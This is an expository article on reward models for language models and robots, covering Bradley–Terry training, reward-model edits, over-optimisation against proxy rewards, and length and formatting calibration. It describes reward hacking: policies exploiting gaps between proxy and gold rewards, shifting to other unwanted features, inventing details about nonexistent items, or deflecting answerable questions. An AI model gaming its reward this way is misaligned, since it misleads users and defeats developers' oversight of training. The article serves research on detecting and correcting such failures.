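# Editing reward models for value alignment, and how policy optimisation finds where the edits fail

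## Reward models, edits to them, and policy optimisation

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to behaviour, such as a chatbot's response or the position of a simulated robot. Developers use the score to train a second system, the policy, to produce behaviour that scores highly. The method suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness in a conversation or a natural way of walking. But a reward model can give high scores to the wrong things, and developers who notice this sometimes change the scores instead of starting again. A reward-model edit is a targeted change of this kind that corrects a known error or adds a requirement.

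The best-known setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. In the basic procedure described by Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers train a language model to answer questions, fit a reward model to human preferences, and then optimise the language model against that reward model. Training has since become more elaborate. When a program can check an answer, as in mathematics, developers often train on the result of the check. Learned reward models remain important for style, tone and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

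### Learning a reward from people

Most reward models for language are trained on comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, usually under the developer's guidelines. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) points out that these judgments often combine several aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and that the reward model has to express them all in one number.

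The Bradley–Terry formula connects the number to the comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. To build the model, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into a single score. They then adjust the whole network to minimise

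$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over the data, where $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one the annotator rejected. The loss is large when the rejected response has the higher score. Only the difference enters, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences.

Demonstrations are the other main source. Inverse reinforcement learning uses recordings of an expert at work to infer a reward that would lead a policy to behave the same way. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, distinguish this from imitation learning, which copies the behaviour directly without producing a reward. They also count RLHF as inverse reinforcement learning in a broad sense, since it too infers an objective from human evidence. In robotics,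 Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a reward model trained to reconstruct the states in expert recordings. The score of a new state depends on how well the model reconstructs it.

### Where the learned reward is wrong

Both kinds of data cover a tiny part of what a policy could do, and the reward model's scores for everything else are extrapolations. Malomgré and Simoens give the example of a robot learning to walk. A reward model fitted to recordings of walking might also give a high score to some odd stationary pose, and a policy could then learn to hold that pose instead of walking.

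More data of the same kind may not show which reward function is right. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, stress that many different reward functions explain the same preferences, at any sample size. Suppose annotators prefer thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be long. A reward for thoroughness and a reward for length will agree on most comparisons, so the data give little reason to choose between them. Sun and van der Schaar make a similar point about demonstrations, where different assumptions yield different rewards from the same behaviour.

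Some of the resulting errors are well documented. The standard example is rewarding length, and developers also try to stop reward models from rewarding flattery, or sycophancy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured the effect of formatting by deleting headers, bold type and list markers from 18,537 responses while keeping every other character. Their reward model's score fell by almost half a standard deviation on average.

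Other errors involve values more directly. In the 2025 study of ten open reward models, Christian and colleagues used each model to score every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or word fragment) as an answer to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. One model gave a word for gay people one of the lowest scores among roughly 128,000 tokens, close to the scores for fragments of computer code. They suggest the likely cause is that such words appear mostly in the rejected examples of harmlessness data. If so, the model could have learned to penalise the words without any annotator intending it.

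A reward model can also have biases that don't come from annotators. Reward models are built from language models, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined how much they keep of the original model's values. They compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, using 54 variants of the "greatest thing" question and word lists validated by psychologists. The Llama models ranked words of agency, such as "success" and "capability", higher than the Gemma models did, while the Gemma models ranked words of communion, such as "love" and "friends", higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as it should if the rankings reflect real valuations. The effect was medium-sized and relative, since the Llama models' top ten answers still contained more words of communion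 than of agency, on average.

The underlying language models already showed the same split in the probabilities they assign to these words. To rule out differences in preference data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from one small Llama and one small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Across runs of different sizes, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. That figure looks more like a property of this pair of models than a general threshold, because models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. Another group's pair of reward models still had a marked gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

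Most of this evidence concerns one-word answers and a single contrast between values, so it does not establish how large such leanings are in ordinary conversation. It does show that careful annotation does not guarantee a reward model free of inherited leanings. A developer who dislikes such a leaning can gather far more data, start from a different base model, or edit the reward.

### Two reasons for an edit

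In the cases so far, the edit corrects a score that departs from what the designers wanted because the data expressed it imperfectly. An edit can also add a value or norm that the data never expressed. Malomgré and Simoens tested rules about keeping clear of walls, staying in lane and keeping a distance from other agents. These rules may be absent from the demonstrations or even conflict with them, so the reward model may reflect its training data perfectly and still need to change.

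Corrections and added norms need different tests. New comparisons from the same annotators can show whether a correction for length has worked. They are a poor test of an added norm, because by assumption those annotators were not asked about it, and a successful edit might lower the reward model's agreement with the old data.

Wang and colleagues list several ways to edit a reward model: subtracting penalties from the score, retraining on more or cleaner data, combining several reward models, and checking a fraction of the samples against a stronger judge. Malomgré and Simoens lower the reward locally, around states that a checker has flagged, without changing the underlying network. With any of these methods, teams learn whether the edit worked only after training a policy on the edited reward. Wang and colleagues estimate that a training run takes hundreds of GPU-hours, and say that teams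 therefore evaluate most edits on short runs or not at all.

### Training a policy on the score

A policy is a probability distribution over responses, $\pi(y \mid x)$, or, for a robot, over actions. Training repeats a cycle in which the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make the higher-scoring responses more likely.

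The true reward is what the designers want, and they can rarely observe it. The proxy reward is the score the policy trains on. The gold reward is a stronger judge's score, which experimenters use as a measurable stand-in for the true reward. Over-optimisation occurs when training continues past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings a higher true reward. Gao and colleagues measured this effect systematically in 2023.

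To limit it, developers penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the policy as it stood before this stage of training. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

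The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from the old one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each prompt, it is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows when the new policy favours responses that the old one rarely gave. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

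This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

The exponential factor scales each response's reference probability up or down according to its score, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one for each prompt. A response that the reference policy could never produce stays at zero, whatever its score. If two responses start with the same nonzero probability and their rewards differ by one point, the higher-scoring one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$.

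Since reward and $\beta$ appear only as a ratio, doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. An edit that stretches or shrinks the scores therefore changes the strength of optimisation as well as its direction. As Lamparth and colleagues note, two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still lead to different policies. (Some papers, including Sun and van der Schaar's, use $\beta$ for the inverse quantity, which multiplies the reward.) The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real runs may not reach. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the policy's response to an edit levelled off at about half of what the formula implies.

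Best-of-N is a simpler way to optimise. Developers draw N responses from a fixed policy, score them with the reward model, and keep the highest-scoring one. This changes no parameters, and developers can do it while a system is in use. Increasing N strengthens the optimisation, as lowering $\beta$ does in training, because a larger draw gives rare, high-scoring responses more chances to appear.

### Editing a predictor and editing a reward

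Editing a reward model differs from editing a network that makes predictions. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* gives the example of a language model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. Some methods change the weights that hold the association, while others redirect the affected questions to a separate memory. Such edits have faults, including spill-over into unrelated contexts. But people still ask about the Eiffel Tower in much the same words after the edit, so if it fails on one phrasing in a hundred, the old answer comes back about one time in a hundred.

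The inputs to an edited reward model change during policy optimisation because, as Malomgré and Simoens emphasise, the policy is being optimised against the same reward surface that the edit changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edit deals correctly with 99 in 100 of the current policy's responses but leaves the hundredth with a score above all the others. Best-of-100 will return an uncorrected response whenever the draw contains at least one, which happens about 63% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). If uncorrected responses lead by one point and all other responses score equally, the formula for the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the uncorrected share from 1% to more than 99%. Selection on the score is enough to produce both results, without any motive on the policy's part.

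The contrast is not absolute, because the essay also describes users who respond to an edit by feeding the deleted information back to the model through the prompt. But that requires someone to work against the edit, whereas policy training puts pressure on it as part of the ordinary procedure.

Lamparth and colleagues define an audit distribution and a policy-induced distribution. The audit distribution is the fixed set of prompts and responses on which developers test a reward model or estimate an edit, typically a public benchmark of preference pairs. The policy-induced distribution consists of prompts and the policy's own responses to them, so it shifts during training. If developers measure how strongly the score depends on length across the audit distribution and subtract exactly that much, an audit for length on the same examples will pass because the edit was fitted to them. On the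 newly trained policy's responses, the edited score may depend on length again, or depend more on some other feature. Bias substitution occurs when the policy shifts to another unwanted feature and the true reward does not rise.

An edit to a reward model may correct the reward only on the examples its makers examined. Optimisation then moves the policy towards the outputs that the edited model scores highest, including any for which the correction fails. The original fault may persist or be replaced by a new one, and tests on the original examples can miss either problem.

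## How a policy over-optimises a learned reward model

Over-optimisation can occur even when nobody has edited the reward model, so a policy that deteriorates after an edit might have deteriorated anyway. The baseline for judging an edit is therefore the over-optimisation that occurs with the unedited model.

### The gold-reward experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed the experiment that much later work builds on. Tracking the true reward through training would take many human ratings, so they replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters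 against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning. This optimisation didn't use the gold score, so the score could serve as a separate measure of quality.

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. Single prompts are noisy, and on this one the gold score recovered with a much larger number of responses. The smooth pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

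### The two curves

Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* uses KL divergence to measure the amount of optimisation. If a developer keeps drawing responses until one falls in a chosen subset, the KL divergence is the negative natural logarithm of that subset's probability. A divergence of 4 is therefore as selective as accepting only the top 1.8% of responses.

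The fitted curves, with constants $a$ and $b$ that differ between the two methods, are

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constant $a$ sets how fast the gold reward would grow without over-optimisation, and $b$ sets how quickly that growth declines. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-N, $a - 2bd = 0$, so the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$, with height $a^2/(4b)$. For reinforcement learning, $a - b\log d - b = 0$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, with height $be^{a/b-1}$.

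For best-of-N, the usual formula converts N into a divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

If no two responses tie, the winner's position $u$ in the ranking of all possible responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, has probability density $Nu^{N-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives the formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$ for the KL divergence of best-of-$N$ sampling from the original policy. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound. For example, if the original policy splits its probability evenly between two responses, the divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 for $N = 1{,}000$.

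Gao and colleagues plot their constants without listing them, so the values in this example are illustrative. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the best-of-N curve peaks at $d = 2$, a divergence of 4, which takes about 147 samples. The gold reward has then risen by 1.0, in units of its standard deviation. At $d = 3$, which takes about 22,000 samples, the gain is down to 0.75. A developer who draws 22,000 samples therefore uses several thousand times as many as best-of-6 needs for the same gain, and the proxy score does not show the decline.

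For reinforcement learning with $a = 0.45$ and $b = 0.15$, the gain peaks at 1.1 when $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, a divergence of about 55. Beyond the peak, the gain also falls more slowly than it does with best-of-N. At twice the peak distance, reinforcement learning still has about 61% of its peak gain, whereas best-of-N has lost all of its gain, whatever the constants.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, and it still fitted when they later ran the experiment up to N = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement-learning form by trying several, and it can't be right near the start of training because its slope there is infinite.

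KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, they explain that they used KL mostly because earlier work had.

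### What more data and larger models change

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly changed with proxy size, while $b$ fell smoothly, roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training a proxy on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, whereas training it on 8,000 distinct comparisons helped substantially.

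Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

They did not find a clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gold rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. If developers have $M$ comparisons, the gain in gold reward is at most

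$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the rest. The best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average, so the amount of optimisation the data can support grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. Ignoring $p$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about 41%.

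To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, the square root of $\log M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, so the rule still needs testing in policy training.

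Newer reward models often write out a judgment instead of producing only a score. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that larger policies and larger judges are both associated with higher gold ratings. The finding is based on 16 configurations and a formula with six fitted coefficients, and the paper warns against reading it as a universal law.

### Why the gold reward can fall

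Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain a fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Selecting a response with proxy score $s$ then gives an expected gold reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise and the gold reward have equal variance, gold reward rises by half as much as proxy reward, so optimising the proxy further never lowers gold reward.

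Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would reward length without limit, even where more text adds nothing. On this account, the constant $b$ measures how badly the proxy extrapolates, which would explain why $b$ shrinks as proxies get larger. The account is plausible, but the fitted curves do not establish it.

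The effect of a reward model's error depends on how the error relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The proxy ranks responses perfectly even though every score is wrong, so best-of-N cannot cause a systematic decline in true reward.

Developers can also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model partway through optimisation. If the constants stay the same and the total distance is divided evenly into $k$ rounds, Gao and colleagues' curve implies an extra gold reward of $b\,d\log k$. Going from one round to two would then add as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each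 round, consistent with this prediction.

### Preference training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct preference methods also over-optimise, even though they skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The researchers trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven values of $\beta$, with GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Under the loosest constraints, the best results came after training on only a quarter of the data. The largest model was more robust, and with one of the methods it showed little or no over-optimisation.

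Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-N curve, fitted them about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact formula. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to preference data that leave much of the policy's behaviour undetermined. If one annotator prefers response 1 to response 2, another prefers the reverse, and nobody has seen response 3, a policy that nearly always gives response 3 has as low a training loss as one that alternates between the first two.

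### Measuring the part of the gain that is not real

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, studied what a policy gains when the gold reward stops improving. They borrow the term rent from economics, where it covers income that a firm obtains from a regulator without producing anything of matching value. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, rent is

$$\rho(x,y) = z_p(x,y) - z_g(x,y),$$

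where $z_p$ and $z_g$ are the proxy and gold rewards, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the same reference responses. Their capture index is the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward does not match:

$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p}.$$

If training raises the proxy reward by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4. An index above 1 means the gold reward has fallen.

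The team built the policies and proxies from Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They trained all the proxies on one pool of comparisons, to which the three families contributed equally. The Qwen proxy was the most accurate when all had equal data, so for the main experiment the team trained it on only 3,000 comparisons to match the Llama proxy. Both then predicted 79.8% of held-out preferences correctly. The team trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against each of these two proxies for 600 steps, three times per combination, with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.005$.

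The gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, which agreed with each other on 91.4% of test pairs. Two judges from the unrelated Gemma family agreed with the average on 85.4% and 86.4% of pairs. Another judge, Claude Haiku, agreed on 87% of the pairs it decided but abstained more often.

At the end of training, the capture index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen policies and 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama policies, so between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain was not matched by a gain in the gold reward. This share grew during training. In one run it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, and the gold reward peaked at step 370. Pure noise, as described earlier, would have kept the share constant. Teams use short runs to evaluate edits, but a run that ended at step 50 would have shown almost none of the problem.

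The gold reward then levelled off, whereas in the 2022 experiment it collapsed. It ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang, Du and colleagues credit the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had set to zero in most of their runs. Wang, Du and colleagues saw a larger drop with a looser penalty than with tighter ones, but they compared only single runs.

The gold score can fall after its peak instead of levelling off. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies with rewards based on checklists of criteria, then tested them on prompts from a different distribution. In a medical task, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a science task, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

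More training data for the proxy helped again. With best-of-64, Wang, Du and colleagues found that the average capture index fell from 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. Whether the proxy and the policy came from the same model family mattered much less. Proxies scored responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but optimisation did not increase this bias.

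### Two reward models with different gaps

The two proxies were equally accurate, but training against them produced very different policies. Wang, Du and colleagues tested the policies with 300 factual questions and 300 requests about studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist. The honest response to a request in the second set is that the policy cannot verify the item.

| Policy | Proxy used in training | Factual questions: correct | Factual questions: no answer | Nonexistent items: invented details |
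|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

When asked about nonexistent items, policies trained against the Qwen proxy almost always invented details. They had often done so before training, so the increase was modest. Training against the Llama proxy had a larger effect. Those policies mostly stopped inventing things, but they also stopped answering questions that have answers, and typically explained how to look the answer up instead. If tested only on nonexistent items, they would seem to have become more honest.

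Neither proxy could check facts. Before training, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty, so inventing more could raise the reward. The Llama proxy showed no such gap on the Qwen policy's responses, and by the end of training it scored invention lower. On the Llama policy's initial responses, however, it scored invention about 0.56 higher, yet that policy ended up deflecting. Comparing the scores of two behaviours before training is not enough to predict what a policy will learn, because a third behaviour may score higher than either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues take up this prediction problem for edits.

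Sycophancy followed another pattern, with the policies agreeing with users' wrong suggestions about as often after training as before. Responses that adopted a wrong suggestion had gold rewards 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than responses that didn't, but the proxies scored the two about the same. Wang, Du and colleagues conclude that optimisation amplifies faults that the reward model favours and leaves alone those that it merely fails to penalise. An edit to the reward model may therefore be less urgent for a fault that is common in the current policy than for a rarer one that the reward model scores higher.

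Removing the formatting from responses eliminated 35% of the rent for the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen proxy, but at most 4% for either policy trained on the Llama proxy. Longer responses were associated with 14% to 30% of the rent, although this estimate is correlational and overlaps with the effect of formatting. A correction for formatting that helps with one reward model may do very little for another, even when the two are equally accurate.

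### What a gold reward model can stand in for

A gold reward model makes these experiments affordable and repeatable. Researchers can use it to show that a policy has exploited the difference between two reward models, and how that difference grows with training. In Gao and colleagues' design, the gold model is the true reward by definition, since it produced every label. This makes the problem simpler than it is in practice, because the labels were always consistent and, as Gao and colleagues point out, the design leaves out the difference between what people mark as better and what they want.

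Outside such a design, the gold score is another learned proxy. The policy may drift towards responses on which the gold model is also extrapolating, and a fault that both models share does not count as rent. The two gold models in the rent study belong to the same Skywork series, so using both helps less than it may seem to. The Gemma judges are a better check, and they disagreed with the gold reward on about one pair in seven. The requests about nonexistent things are even more informative, because the right response to them does not depend on any reward model's score.

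The limits are tighter for edits that add a value, because neither a gold model trained on ordinary preferences nor new comparisons from the original annotators may score the policy higher for following the added norm. The capture index would then count that compliance as rent. Testing such an edit requires a gold standard that includes the norm, such as direct checks of behaviour or judgments from people who know what the edit was for.

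## Edits to the score and to the reward head

A global edit changes the reward by applying the same rule to every response. The simplest global edits adjust only the score the network produces. Others change the network's final linear layer, known as the reward head. Both kinds take little compute because they avoid retraining, but they depend on separating an unwanted feature from the good qualities that tend to accompany it.

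### Subtracting a penalty

If a reward model favours long answers, a developer can charge for length:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - c\,|y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the number of characters in the response and $c$ is the price of each one. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tested a common price of 0.001, at which an extra 1,000 characters cost one point. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that turns an even comparison into one that the shorter response wins 73% of the time.

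The right size for the length penalty depends on the reward model, because a one-point difference in score can be large for one model and trivial for another. When Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to rank chatbots, the same penalty had no effect on one model and made another's ranking worse. The penalty also pushes every model towards shorter answers, including models that already favour them. Across 33 reward models, the absolute correlation between score and length averaged 0.29 before the penalty and was still 0.21 after it.

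### Calibrating the score against a feature

Calibration estimates the effect of length from the scores themselves. Huang and colleagues treat each score as a sum,

$$r(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) + b(|y|),$$

where $r^{*}$ is the corrected reward and $b$ is a bias that depends only on length. They collect a batch of scored responses and fit a curve that gives the typical score at each length. The curve consists of many local straight-line fits, each of which gives the most weight to responses of nearby length. Subtracting the curve from the scores gives the calibrated reward. Because the curve can bend, the method can handle a model that rewards length up to a point and then stops. It needs no new annotations, and 300,000 responses took 30 seconds on one processor.

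Huang and colleagues treat the whole curve as bias because they assume that the true difference in reward between two responses averages zero, whatever their lengths. This assumption is the weak point, because if the longer answers in the batch really are better on average, the curve includes that advantage and calibration removes it.

On RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs, calibration combined with a length penalty raised the 33 models' scores by an average of 3.11 points, and no model lost more than about one point. Calibration alone reduced the average correlation with length from 0.29 to 0.02, but this reduction is less informative than it looks because Huang and colleagues fitted the curve to the same responses on which they measured the correlation. Calibrating for formatting, measured by the number of headers, lists and bold strings, raised the average score by 1.86 points.

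Huang and colleagues then used the calibrated scores to train two language models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they sampled five responses from the model, picked the best and worst by calibrated score, and trained on those pairs with direct preference optimisation. Compared with training on the original scores, calibration raised the length-adjusted win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma. The plain length penalty also helped. But the reward model scored only responses from the original policy, not new ones generated as the policy changed, so the experiment did little to test whether optimisation would exploit any gaps in the correction.

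### Removing a direction from the reward head

In most reward models the last step is a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + \text{constant}.$$

Here $h$ is the network's final internal state, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and $w$ holds one weight for each. Suppose that moving along some direction $p$, a vector of length one, corresponds to a longer response. The dot product $w \cdot p$ is then the amount by which the score rises for each unit of movement. A developer can remove this dependence with a projection:

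$$w' = w - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)\,p.$$

The edit strength $\alpha$ sets how much of the weights' component along $p$ the edit removes. At $\alpha = 1$, none remains. Above 1, the component changes sign, and the model penalises what it used to reward.

Applying the new weights gives $w' \cdot h = w \cdot h - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$, which is the old score minus the reading $p \cdot h$ times a coefficient, $\alpha\,(w \cdot p)$. A projection is therefore also a penalty, but it uses the network's own representation of length instead of the character count. Its coefficient comes from the model's weights, which solves the problem of different scales.

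What remains is to find $p$, and a small error there can do a lot of damage. Take an invented reward model with weights of 1 on quality, 0.8 on length and 0.6 on formatting. A pure length direction, $(0, 1, 0)$, would leave weights of $(1, 0, 0.6)$. Suppose instead that the developer estimated the direction from examples in which the longer responses were also better, and obtained $p = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Then

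$$w \cdot p = 1 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1.24,$$

$$w' = (1,\ 0.8,\ 0.6) - 1.24 \times (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) = (0.256,\ -0.192,\ 0.6).$$

The edit reduced the weight on quality from 1 to 0.256 and made the weight on length negative. The weight on formatting is still 0.6, which is now more than twice the weight on quality. As a result, a response that is one unit more heavily formatted now scores higher than one that is one unit better, which was not the case before the edit.

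Testing on the examples that produced the direction would not reveal any of this. The new weights have no component along $p$, since $0.256 \times 0.6 - 0.192 \times 0.8 = 0$, so the long and short examples receive the same average score and the length bias seems to be gone. Halving the edit strength gives weights of $(0.628, 0.304, 0.6)$, which keeps quality just ahead of formatting but leaves more than a third of the original length weight.

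If the three features are independent and normally distributed with unit variance among the reference policy's responses, the optimal policy for a score raises each feature's average by its weight in that score divided by $\beta$. The edit therefore cuts the gain in quality from $1/\beta$ to $0.256/\beta$, while formatting still rises by $0.6/\beta$. A developer who makes $\beta$ about four times smaller to recover the lost quality will also make the increase in formatting about four times larger.

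### Linear probes

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found directions with linear probes. They took two sets of responses, averaged the final internal state over each set, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to unit norm. To keep the length direction from also capturing quality, they used pairs of correct solutions to the same school maths problem, one about 170 words long and the other a wordier version of about 480. They then removed the direction from the internal state, which changes the score exactly as removing it from the reward head would.

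The length bias varied in sign across the five reward models tested. The oldest model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalised wordiness, sometimes enough to score a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. The projection narrowed the gap in both cases, whereas a fixed length penalty would have made those newer models worse.

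Fein and colleagues also targeted expressions of uncertainty. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average. Removing the hedging direction reduced this loss. It also made the models more likely to score a hedged wrong answer above a direct one, while they still scored direct answers higher on questions they could judge correctly.

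Another test shows that the result can be very sensitive to the edit strength. Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. They then measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model scored highest and whether that model could identify the correct answer. For an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Qwen, the correlation rose from 0.18 without the edit to 0.39 at full strength, but fell to 0.01 at $\alpha = 1.5$. For one built on Llama, it was 0.35 without the edit and at half strength, but fell to 0.13 at full strength. In the Llama model, the direction apparently contained useful information about confidence as well as the bias.

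The side effects on RewardBench2, a general benchmark, were small. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit and did not change after the hedging edit. Fein and colleagues had allowed a loss of up to five points, which is lenient, since about five points separate the top five models on that benchmark.

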